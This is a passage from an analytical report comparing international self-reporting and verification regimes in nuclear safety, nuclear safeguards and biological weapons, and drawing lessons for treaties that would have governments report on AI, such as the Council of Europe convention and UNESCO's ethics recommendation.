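Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022. In its national report for the 2026 meeting, Russia claimed that the plant had passed to its jurisdiction. This left the self-reporting system with two governments that both claimed the right to report on the same six reactors.

The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine could report on the plant, because a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant cannot report on it credibly. It asked the meeting to reject Russia's account. In *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), all EU members except Hungary condemned the Russian claim and praised Ukraine for sending other parties 276 questions during a war. Eleven other countries supported the statement.

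Ukraine has by far the stronger legal claim to jurisdiction over the plant, but its inspectors can no longer enter it. Russia controls the plant but has obvious reasons to describe it as safe. The best outside evidence comes from IAEA staff stationed there, who are not part of the CNS review.

The meeting did not settle the matter. The parties have to adopt the public summary by consensus, so Russia and Ukraine both had to accept the wording. It records that one party could only partly meet its obligations after losing control of an installation in an armed conflict, but it does not name the party. A footnote mentions that some parties disagreed about reporting on the plant. The 26 EU members behind the statement nevertheless welcomed this.

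The IAEA has also had to be careful about how it describes the Zaporizhzhia plant. Britain cited the agency's consistent position that the plant is a Ukrainian installation, but Bellona (2026), an environmental organisation that follows the war's effects on nuclear safety, noticed more neutral wording in the agency's updates from March 2026.

### Missions by invitation

Governments that want a closer examination can ask the IAEA for one. An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission examines the national regulator. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) examines how a company runs a particular plant.

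Japan's 2007 IRRS mission shows how the first kind works. NISA, the Japanese nuclear regulator, first answered a questionnaire that compared its practices with the IAEA's safety standards. Five experts came to Tokyo in February to review the answers, decide which subjects needed more attention and request further documents. The full team arrived in June for six days. André-Claude Lacoste, head of the French regulator, led the team, which had two IAEA staff and ten senior regulators from nine countries.

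The team interviewed officials, met industry representatives and watched NISA carry out an inspection at a nuclear plant. It then gave NISA three kinds of findings: recommendations, suggestions and good practices. The team left a draft at the final meeting, and the IAEA issued the full report in December. The host is supposed to invite a follow-up mission a few years later to check what it has done about the findings.

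An OSART visit is longer and more practical. In early 2009, 13 experts from 12 countries spent 17 days at the Mihama plant in western Japan, where a burst pipe had killed five workers in 2004. The plant's owner had asked for the visit. The team recommended, among other things, better control of flammable materials and stricter rules for entering the main control room.

These missions come closer to verification than the meetings in Vienna, because the experts can watch people at work and question them. But the host chooses whether a mission comes, what it covers and, for a plant visit, which plant the experts see. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit". It also warns readers not to compare countries by counting recommendations, so a mission produces nothing like ICAO's score.

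### What the 2007 mission found in Japan

The 2007 team was largely complimentary. It found a comprehensive legal framework and praised NISA for clear licensing requirements and for learning from past incidents. It also recognised the "open, transparent and learning attitude" of NISA's staff. Its five priorities for improvement were that NISA should:

- clarify how its role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that supervised it;
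- pay more attention to human and organisational causes of accidents;
- plan for its future staffing needs;
- keep building frank but formal relations with the industry;
- continue to develop its own management system.

None of these priorities concerned tsunamis or severe accidents, in which the fuel melts. But the team noted elsewhere that Japanese law had no rules for accidents worse than those a plant's designers had planned for. Officials considered the plants safe enough already, and companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily, at the officials' urging.

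NISA belonged to the ministry of economy, trade and industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power, and some staff moved between NISA and other parts of the ministry. The team nevertheless judged NISA "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency and only suggested that the law could make this clearer. If anything, the team thought NISA was overbearing, because it seemed to overrule the companies instead of listening to them.

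### What Japan told other governments

Two weeks after the team left, an earthquake struck near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, one of the plants they had visited. The shaking at Unit 1 was about two and a half times as strong as the designers had assumed. The reactors shut down safely, but a transformer caught fire and slightly radioactive water leaked into the sea. Staff could not use the emergency response room because the doorway had buckled.

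Japan described all this quite openly in its national report of September 2010, which NISA prepared with help from other ministries, agencies and the power companies' federation. Japan admitted that one company had falsified data, and it listed 63 events that plants had reported to the regulator over three years. After the earthquake, Japan had also invited the IAEA back three times and held an international workshop on what it had learned.

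The report expressed much more confidence about severe accidents. It argued that several layers of protection made such an accident "technologically inconceivable", and that emergency measures could only reduce a risk that was already low.

At the 2008 review meeting, other governments challenged Japan to consider *back-fitting*, which means making existing plants meet newer safety requirements. Japan replied in 2010 that its plants had large enough safety margins, so it had not made back-fitting a general requirement. It did reassess their safety when new knowledge about design appeared.

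The chapter on where to build plants covered earthquakes and aircraft crashes in some detail. It did not mention tsunamis, except perhaps under a general rule that plants should withstand "other postulated natural phenomena". Japan gave a one-sentence answer to the chapter's question about whether conditions at existing sites had changed, and considered only population and land development near the plants.

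Japan's account of the 2007 mission was selective too. Its overview repeated the team's praise and three main findings but referred readers to a website for the recommendations. NISA had planned to invite the follow-up mission in February 2010. It postponed the visit, explaining that a review would be more useful once the agency had carried out more of its planned reforms.

Other governments were due to discuss the 2010 report at the review meeting in April 2011. On 11 March, three weeks before the meeting, a huge earthquake off Japan's north-east coast sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The flood knocked out nearly all the plant's power and three reactors melted down, the kind of accident Japan had called inconceivable.

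### What the parliamentary inquiry found

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of the country's science council. The commission could demand documents, and it interviewed more than 1,100 people. In July 2012 it concluded that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant.

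Its findings differ sharply from some of what Japan and its reviewers had written:

- **The tsunami.** By 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all its power. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The company did not build new defences, and it gave NISA that figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.
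- **Checks on older plants.** Japan had told other governments that companies were making steady progress in re-examining earthquake safety. TEPCO was supposed to finish this work for Fukushima Daiichi in 2009 but had quietly put off its final report until 2016.
- **Loss of power.** In the early 1990s, regulators decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power. They then asked the power companies to help write the justification.
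- **The regulator.** The commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, who lacked expertise and tended to give way to the companies.

The 2007 team thought NISA bullied the industry, while the commission thought the industry had captured NISA. Both could be partly right, since a regulator can be fussy about paperwork and still give way on expensive changes. The commission had much better evidence, because it had legal powers, internal documents and months to use them. It also knew, in hindsight, which danger had mattered.

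### What reviewers missed and what they could not change

Peer review failed to detect some of Japan's problems, but reviewers had noticed others and could not make Japan fix them:

| Problem | What reviewers knew before 2011 | What Japan did before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi | They had not seen TEPCO's calculations | No new sea defences |
| NISA's closeness to the industry | The 2007 team knew how NISA was organised, but judged it effectively independent | NISA stayed inside METI |
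| No general duty to upgrade old plants | Other governments raised it in 2008 | Explained why it saw no need |
| Voluntary preparation for severe accidents | The 2007 team recorded it | Left it voluntary |
| Limits on inspectors | The 2007 mission raised the problem | Introduced a new inspection system in 2009, but serious limits remained |
| No follow-up mission | Japan told other governments that it had postponed the visit | Did not set a new date |

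The tsunami calculations are the clearest case of missing information. NISA did not have the figure of 15.7 metres until the last week before the accident, so it could not have put it in a national report. A visiting team could have asked TEPCO for its latest studies, but the 2007 mission was there to examine the regulator. A government's report can only be as good as the information companies give it, as the Boeing 737 MAX case also showed.

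On NISA's independence, by contrast, the 2007 team had the basic facts but drew a conclusion that now looks wrong. Senior regulators reviewing another regulator may be inclined to trust their hosts, especially when the hosts have been open and prepared well.

On back-fitting and severe accidents, the reviewing governments lacked power more than they lacked knowledge. Japan was candid about both policies, and its peers at least knew enough to raise back-fitting, but they could not insist on a change once Japan had given its reasons. Compulsory upgrades might have prevented the accident, but only if someone had also updated the tsunami estimate.

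The limits on inspectors lasted longest. An IAEA mission returned in January 2016 to review the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced NISA in 2012 and was not part of METI. The team's leader, Philippe Jamet, thought inspectors still were not free to go wherever they wanted at any time. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who had assisted the team, admitted that the 2007 mission had raised the issue and that Japan had never acted on it, according to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016).

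This admission is striking because Japan had told other governments in 2010 that it had introduced a new, improved inspection system the year before. It had done so, but the new system apparently did not solve the problem that the IAEA's experts had raised, and a reader of the national report could hardly have known this.

The 2016 team suggested changing the law to make inspections more effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*. This time Japan did so. A follow-up mission in 2020 found that inspectors could now make unannounced visits at any time, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The change took almost 13 years and came after a nuclear disaster and the creation of a new regulator.

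### Attempts to make review compulsory

In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed that the agency pick nuclear plants at random for safety reviews. It might examine about one in ten of the world's roughly 440 reactors over three years. Governments would have had to agree in advance, but a company could not have kept reviewers away from its worst plant. Some countries wanted to go further and make reviews compulsory.

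Several large nuclear states preferred to keep control of their own regulation. In September 2011, the IAEA's members adopted an action plan that "strongly encouraged" them to host review missions voluntarily and asked each country with nuclear power to invite at least one plant review within three years. Germany, France and Switzerland were among the governments that had hoped for a stronger plan.

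The CNS parties held an extraordinary meeting in August 2012 to discuss Fukushima and the treaty's effectiveness. Switzerland then proposed an amendment on how countries design and build plants. It would have required new plants to avoid releases that cause long-term land contamination in an accident. Governments would also have had to apply this aim to existing plants, which could have meant expensive upgrades. At the 2014 review meeting, a two-thirds majority voted to send the proposal to a special diplomatic conference.

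The United States was the most prominent opponent, and Russia also objected. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries bound by different versions of the treaty. That was a reasonable concern, because an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. But the United States also had about a hundred ageing reactors, and a legal duty to upgrade them could have been costly.

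When the conference met in February 2015, it could not agree on the amendment. The parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead:

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratified it | Not legally binding |
| New plants | Avoid long-term contamination outside the site | Much the same aim |
| Existing plants | Apply the same aim when choosing improvements | Assess regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements |
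| Check | National reports and peer review | National reports and peer review |

The declaration gave reviewers a clearer standard to ask about, and governments have had to cover it in their national reports since the 2017 meeting. The parties agreed in 2026 that national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with its principles. The parties based this conclusion on governments' own accounts, so it is weak evidence that old plants have become safer.

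The European Union went further than the CNS in July 2014, when it adopted a law with a safety objective similar to Switzerland's. The law also required member states to take part in joint reviews of a chosen safety topic at least every six years. Compulsory review was therefore possible among governments that already accepted common laws and a court to enforce them. The CNS has no such court, and its parties include countries that are at war with each other.

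### The case for voluntary review and the case against it

Supporters of voluntary review argue that people speak more freely when nobody will punish them. Soviet experts gave the IAEA a surprisingly frank account of Chernobyl in August 1986, only four months after their government had tried to keep quiet about it. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety credited the treaty's "incentive nature" for frank discussion at one of their earlier meetings. Japan's 2010 report offers some support too, since a government that expected sanctions for refusing to upgrade old plants might have described its policy more vaguely.

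Governments can also learn from the process. A regulator that has to explain every part of its system to foreign experts may notice gaps before the experts do, and a country building its first plant can ask experienced regulators for advice. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, surveyed the treaty's parties for *Nuclear Safety* (2010). Most of those that responded found the treaty useful, and they particularly valued its requirements for strong, independent regulators and regular national reports. But the respondents take part in the reviews themselves, and they answered before the Fukushima accident.

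Voluntary review also keeps more countries in the CNS, which now has 98 parties, seven more than at the previous review meeting. Some parties would probably leave if foreign inspectors could arrive without an invitation.

One argument against this system is that candour did not protect Japan. Its government openly told others about several policies that later looked dangerous, but this did not lead to change. Reviewers could raise a problem again three years later, but a government could give the same answer each time. Confidential debates also make it harder for journalists and voters to put pressure on their own government, which may be the only pressure it takes seriously.

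Invited missions have a similar weakness, because a country can enjoy the praise and delay the follow-up. NISA was not obviously trying to hide anything when it postponed the 2010 visit, and its explanation may have been sincere, but the postponement delayed outside review either way.

Making the existing reviews compulsory would have solved only part of the problem. A fixed date for the follow-up would have forced NISA to explain in February 2010, a year before the tsunami, what it had done about the 2007 recommendations. But the reviews would still have relied on the same experts with the same access, and those experts had already judged NISA effectively independent. To find the danger at Fukushima Daiichi, somebody would have had to ask TEPCO for its tsunami calculations and have the right to see them.

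## Nuclear material and biological weapons: declarations with and without inspection

Governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which sends inspectors to measure it. They also declare their biological laboratories to one another, but no one inspects them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied both arrangements and concluded that any international agreement on AI would probably need verification. The history of the two treaties gives this conclusion some support, but it also shows that inspectors can check declared sites for years and miss undeclared ones.

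### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA calls its inspection system *safeguards*. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. These inspections are a legal duty, unlike safety missions, which take place only when a state invites them.

A state first declares how much material it has and describes its nuclear plants. It then reports every change, such as an import or a shipment to another plant. From time to time the plant's operator measures the whole stock, and inspectors check the result against the records:

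material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

At a reactor, the answer should be zero, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. Plants that handle powders and liquids always have some discrepancy, since no measurement is exact. Take a plant that makes plutonium fuel, with invented quantities:

| Item | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 kg |
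| Receipts | 500 kg |
| Shipments | 480 kg |
| Closing stock according to the records | 220 kg |
| Closing stock as measured | 217 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 3 kg |

The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.5% at this type of plant, which is 2.5 kg for the 500 kg that came in. Measurement error alone would produce a gap of 3 kg or more about one time in nine, so inspectors would have little reason for alarm. It would produce a gap of 8 kg or more less than one time in a thousand.

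A gap of 8 kg would also matter because that is the *significant quantity* for plutonium, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs.

The method works less well at large plants. The expected error is 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If 5,000 kg passes through in a year, the standard error is 50 kg, or more than six significant quantities. A thief could also take 2 kg a year from the smaller plant for four years, and the gap would stay within one standard error each year. If the errors are independent, the total gap would be 8 kg with a standard error of 5 kg, which is suspicious but far from proof.

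The IAEA checks states' declarations with cameras, seals and laboratory samples. It also compares the exporting country's record of a shipment with the importing country's record, so a government that falsifies its exports needs the importing country to falsify its records too.

### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its first declaration, on 4 May, North Korea was surprisingly open in some ways. It listed two large reactors under construction and a nearly finished plant for extracting plutonium, none of which the IAEA had officially known about. It said it had extracted plutonium there only once, in 1990.

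Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from separating it. If both came from the same batch of fuel, their chemistry should match. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. One of those isotopes decays slowly into americium, which lets a laboratory estimate when someone separated the plutonium.

The results began to contradict North Korea's declaration in July, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel. The plutonium and the waste also did not match each other, or North Korea's claim that it had extracted plutonium only once. North Korea therefore probably had undeclared plutonium, but the IAEA could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

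The IAEA wanted to examine two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Doing so might have settled the question. Its officials had briefly visited one in September and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had an underground level. The IAEA's Director General told its board that the other site had fresh landscaping.

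North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the information. On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.

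Inspection had exposed North Korea's false declaration in less than a year, but inspectors did not gain access as a result. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test. A decade after the declaration, the IAEA still could not confirm that it was correct and complete, according to the agency's *Report by the Director General*. Inspectors have not been in the country since April 2009.

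### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Iraq hid its programme from inspectors much more successfully. Until the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found it in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in other buildings there and at undeclared sites elsewhere.

After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme. In June 1991 inspectors, helped by foreign intelligence, photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

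A declaration is *correct* if everything on it is true, and *complete* if nothing is missing. A government can pass every test of correctness if it keeps its secret work well away from its declared work. Iraq's declared fuel matched its records, so checks for correctness did not reveal its secret work. North Korea's declared and undeclared plutonium apparently came from the same plant, so samples taken to check the declared plutonium revealed signs of the undeclared plutonium.

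The IAEA's agreements already covered undeclared material, but its inspectors had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 the agency began looking for ways to check that states' declarations were complete, and in 1997 its board adopted the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, which may contain traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone.

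Accepting an additional protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have one in force. For these states, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This conclusion means only that the agency has evaluated all its information and found no sign of non-peaceful use.

### Iran

As Wasil and colleagues recount, Iran's secret nuclear work was also exposed from outside the inspection system, by an exiled opposition group in 2002, and IAEA inspections then found that Iran had broken its obligations.

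Since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the agency's inspectors have visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). They cannot verify Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which they should normally check every month. At 60% enrichment, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November.

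Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions allow, but it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It also worries that others will misuse information it gives the IAEA. Shortly before the strikes, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. Iran has obvious reasons to hide its uranium, but a government that expects an attack also has a real reason not to disclose its sites.

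### The yearly forms on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nothing like material accountancy, and such a system would be hard to design. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial, so the amount it held last year is weak evidence of the amount it could have next month. Vaccine makers and weapons makers also use much of the same equipment.

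Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year through *confidence-building measures*. The reporting forms now cover laboratories, vaccine factories, disease outbreaks, the publication of research, national laws, current defence programmes, and past weapons and defence programmes.

Participation was poor for decades, with fewer than half of the members reporting in any year until 2021, according to *BWC confidence building measures* by Shearer, Potter and colleagues. It has since improved. By 12 September, the BWC Implementation Support Unit had counted 108 reports for 2025, from 57% of the members. The record at the time was 113.

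More submissions do not make the forms more accurate. The treaty does not legally oblige states to submit them, and nobody has the job of analysing the answers. Many governments also restrict who can read theirs, so outside researchers cannot analyse those forms either.

A member that suspects another can ask the Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request. Russia made the first such request in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme. The Council voted against investigating.

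### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention but broke it from the start. Its secret programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. It produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

Other governments had one serious warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. When yearly declarations began in 1987, the Soviet government took part but did not declare the programme.

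Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its scale. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, followed him to the West and gave the United States a fuller account in 1992. The same year, Russia's new government admitted that the programme had existed.

Wasil and colleagues say the convention failed to detect the programme because it lacked verification and relied on self-reporting. The lack of verification is the stronger reason, because there was no declaration form to falsify during the programme's first 14 years.

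Inspectors might also have struggled. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes, knowing from Pasechnik what to look for. They saw equipment that made little sense for peaceful research, including a chamber for testing explosives, but their hosts denied everything and the visitors could not prove them wrong.

### Why the verification talks failed in 2001

The end of the Cold War gave governments a chance to add inspections to the convention. An expert group, VEREX, studied possible methods in 1992 and 1993. A separate body of member states, the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a protocol in 1995, though Wasil and colleagues credit VEREX with the protocol.

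By 2001 the group had a draft that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random. A member could also have asked for an investigation of any site it suspected, declared or not.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, warned that it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". This is the problem of completeness that Iraq had exposed ten years earlier. The American government also had two other objections, and supporters of the draft had answers to all three:

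| American objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A cheat could work at a site it did not have to declare | No system catches everyone; visits would make cheating harder, and investigations could reach undeclared sites |
| Visitors could learn drug companies' trade secrets | Hosts could limit what visitors saw, as chemical companies already did under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Visits could reveal weaknesses in biological defences | States could protect sensitive details, and already listed their defence programmes on the yearly forms |

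The first objection was fair, but the objections conflicted, because visits thorough enough to catch a determined cheat would put more secrets at risk. Critics complained that American negotiators had pushed for weaker inspections and then called the result too weak. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biological defence projects that the United States had not listed on its yearly forms, including one that had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The United States said the projects were legal, but the report suggested another reason for its reluctance to accept visits.

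Iraq offers the best evidence on whether biological inspections can work. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Confronted with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, but it admitted filling weapons with them only after a senior official defected in August. The inspectors had needed four years to get the first admission, even with powers that Iraq accepted only because it had lost a war. The 2001 draft would have given inspectors much weaker powers.

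The Ad Hoc Group could act only by consensus, so the American decision ended its work. According to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, several delegates had wanted to continue.

The need for consensus is still an obstacle. A new working group has discussed verification, among other subjects, since 2023. In December 2025 the convention's members were due to meet for three days, but they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure and finished on the first day, according to the meeting's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The working group's tenth session was due to open on 7 December 2026.

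### The lessons for AI

Wasil and colleagues recommend on-site inspections, challenge inspections and continuous monitoring for AI agreements. They argue that inspection powers have been vital to the IAEA, while the lack of them has undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. This is true, but inspectors were rarely the first to find a secret programme:

| Programme | Access inspectors had at the time | What first exposed it |
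|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Declared sites | War, wider inspection powers and intelligence |
| North Korea, nuclear | Declared sites, with sampling | IAEA samples |
| Iran, nuclear | Declared sites | An opposition group |
| Soviet Union, biological | None | Defectors |

These four cases suggest that inspection works best alongside other sources of information. A defector's story is easier to dismiss if nobody can visit the site, and inspectors need someone to tell them which site to visit. An AI agreement would therefore probably need to protect whistleblowers as well as give inspectors a right of access. These cases cannot show how many governments gave up on secret programmes because they expected inspectors to find them, so the comparison may understate the value of inspection.

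The failure of the 2001 protocol also supports their warning that states must balance openness against protecting commercial and military secrets. Such secrets would be at least as valuable in AI. The North Korean case supports their point that inspectors depend on others for enforcement.

Shared benefits may encourage states to join, but they do not guarantee honest declarations. North Korea signed the NPT in 1985 partly because the Soviet Union had promised it nuclear power reactors, but its declaration seven years later was dishonest.

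Inspectors could plausibly keep accounts of AI chips, as they do of uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training frontier AI takes huge data centres and scarce chips, and that only one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain. A trained AI model is more like a germ, because anyone who has the file can copy it without removing the original.

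The IAEA's rules are also looser for the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. These states offer the agency a list of sites, and it chooses which of them to inspect. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving the leading AI powers, the United States and China, permanent seats or extra votes in an AI agreement. If those two countries also got a similar exemption, inspectors would have the least access where companies build most frontier AI.

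## What governments now report about AI

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force requires governments to report how dangerous the AI systems in their countries are. AI has no equivalent of the declarations that states send the IAEA about nuclear material, or of the 24-hour notifications they send WHO. Governments have agreed to narrower reporting on how they carry out a set of ethical principles and, under a treaty that has not taken effect, on how they protect human rights from AI. They learn about frontier AI in other countries mostly from companies, researchers and national testing institutes.

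### The Council of Europe's reporting duty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 24 requires each party to send a report within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter", without fixing the interval.

The report must describe what the state has done about AI used by public authorities and about risks from AI in the private sector. This makes it a capacity report, but a limited one, because a government could fill it with laws, guidance and training courses without mentioning any harmful systems.

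The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the member governments, which will decide on the format and process. The treaty does not specify whether governments will question one another about their reports or whether the public will be able to read them. The Conference can make recommendations, but these are not legally binding, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. It also has no fixed meeting schedule, unlike the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, who meet every three years.

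Two other articles could make the reports more useful. Under Article 25, parties must exchange information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or at companies. This is the closest the treaty comes to requiring notification, but the duty applies only "as appropriate" and has no deadline. Article 26 requires every party to have an independent domestic body that oversees compliance. That body would be well placed to check the national report before the government submits it, but the treaty does not give it this task.

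While governments were still considering the draft, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly expected the reporting duty and peer pressure to "foster advances over time". The record on nuclear safety gives some reason to doubt this. Other governments urged Japan to consider upgrading its older nuclear plants, and Japan explained why it saw no need.

### What the treaty leaves out

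Article 3 sets the limits of the convention, and therefore of the reports:

| Activity | Does the treaty cover it? |
|---|---|
| A ministry uses AI to decide welfare claims | Yes |
| Police use AI to investigate burglaries | Yes |
| A company sells a chatbot to the public | Yes, but the state chooses how to deal with it |
| An intelligence agency uses AI to protect national security | The state need not apply the treaty |
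| An army uses AI to choose targets | No |
| A company trains a model that it has not yet made available | No, unless its testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

According to the explanatory report, the drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute. Activities under the national security exception must still comply with international law, including human rights law, but governments do not have to report on them. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the exception weakens the treaty and gave the example of Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

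General-purpose AI makes the national security exception harder to apply. A bank and an intelligence agency may use the same model, with the same flaws. Under the explanatory report, such "dual use" systems remain within the treaty when their purpose is unrelated to national security. A government could therefore report on the bank's use of the model without disclosing a serious fault the agency had found in it.

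For frontier AI, the exclusion of unreleased systems probably matters more. Companies learn a great deal about a model's dangers while still training and testing it. A model could also do harm before its release, for example if someone stole it. The duty to exchange information in Article 25 covers research, so governments could share such findings, but nothing obliges them to put the findings in their reports.

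States can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU said it would apply the principles through its AI Act. The reports may therefore be difficult to compare on companies, which build most frontier AI.

The convention has no separate questions about frontier AI. Its definition of an AI system covers both the most capable models and simple programs that sort job applications, and a state could satisfy Article 24 without distinguishing between them.

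### The earliest possible reports

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

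The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four countries had ratified it at the end of October, it could not have been in force in December. Suppose instead that the fifth ratification arrives on 15 January 2027:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | The fifth signatory ratifies |
| 1 May 2027 | The treaty takes effect |
| By 1 May 2028 | The Conference of the Parties agrees on its rules by consensus |
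| By 1 May 2029 | The first five parties submit their first reports |

The first reports might arrive almost five years after the treaty opened for signature, and they would come from few of the countries that matter most for frontier AI. The United States has signed but not ratified. China did not take part in the drafting, so it can join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

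### UNESCO's reports and readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a much wider membership. In November 2021 its 193 members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which sets out principles on issues such as privacy, fairness and human oversight. The Recommendation is not a treaty, and the OECD policy database's entry on it, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes implementation as voluntary. But UNESCO's constitution requires members to report what they have done about its recommendations, so a government that ignores the principles must still report to UNESCO.

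When UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation, Audrey Azoulay, then head of the agency, said it would ask them to "report regularly on their progress and practices", according to an announcement that Beijing Normal University reposted. UNESCO usually asks for reports on its recommendations every four years, a long gap given how fast AI changes. The recommendation came out a year before ChatGPT and does not address frontier AI separately.

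The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again on 31 December 2026, after which it will have no duty to report to UNESCO.

UNESCO also offers governments a more detailed exercise, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates to 2023. UNESCO describes it as a tool for carrying out the recommendation. The government and UNESCO do the assessment together. A national expert or research institute usually collects the answers and consults officials, companies, universities and civil society. The questions cover five subjects:

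| Subject | Examples of what it asks about |
|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Data protection laws, a national AI strategy |
| Society and culture | Internet access, gaps between men and women, public attitudes |
| Economy | Investment in AI, workers with AI skills |
| Science and education | AI research, university courses |
| Technology and infrastructure | Electricity, internet connections, computing power |

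Each assessment produces a country report with recommendations but no ranking. For example, UNDP published the *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* in November 2025. Several dozen countries had started or finished an assessment by 2025. UNESCO often counts started and finished assessments together, so its headline figure is higher than the number finished.

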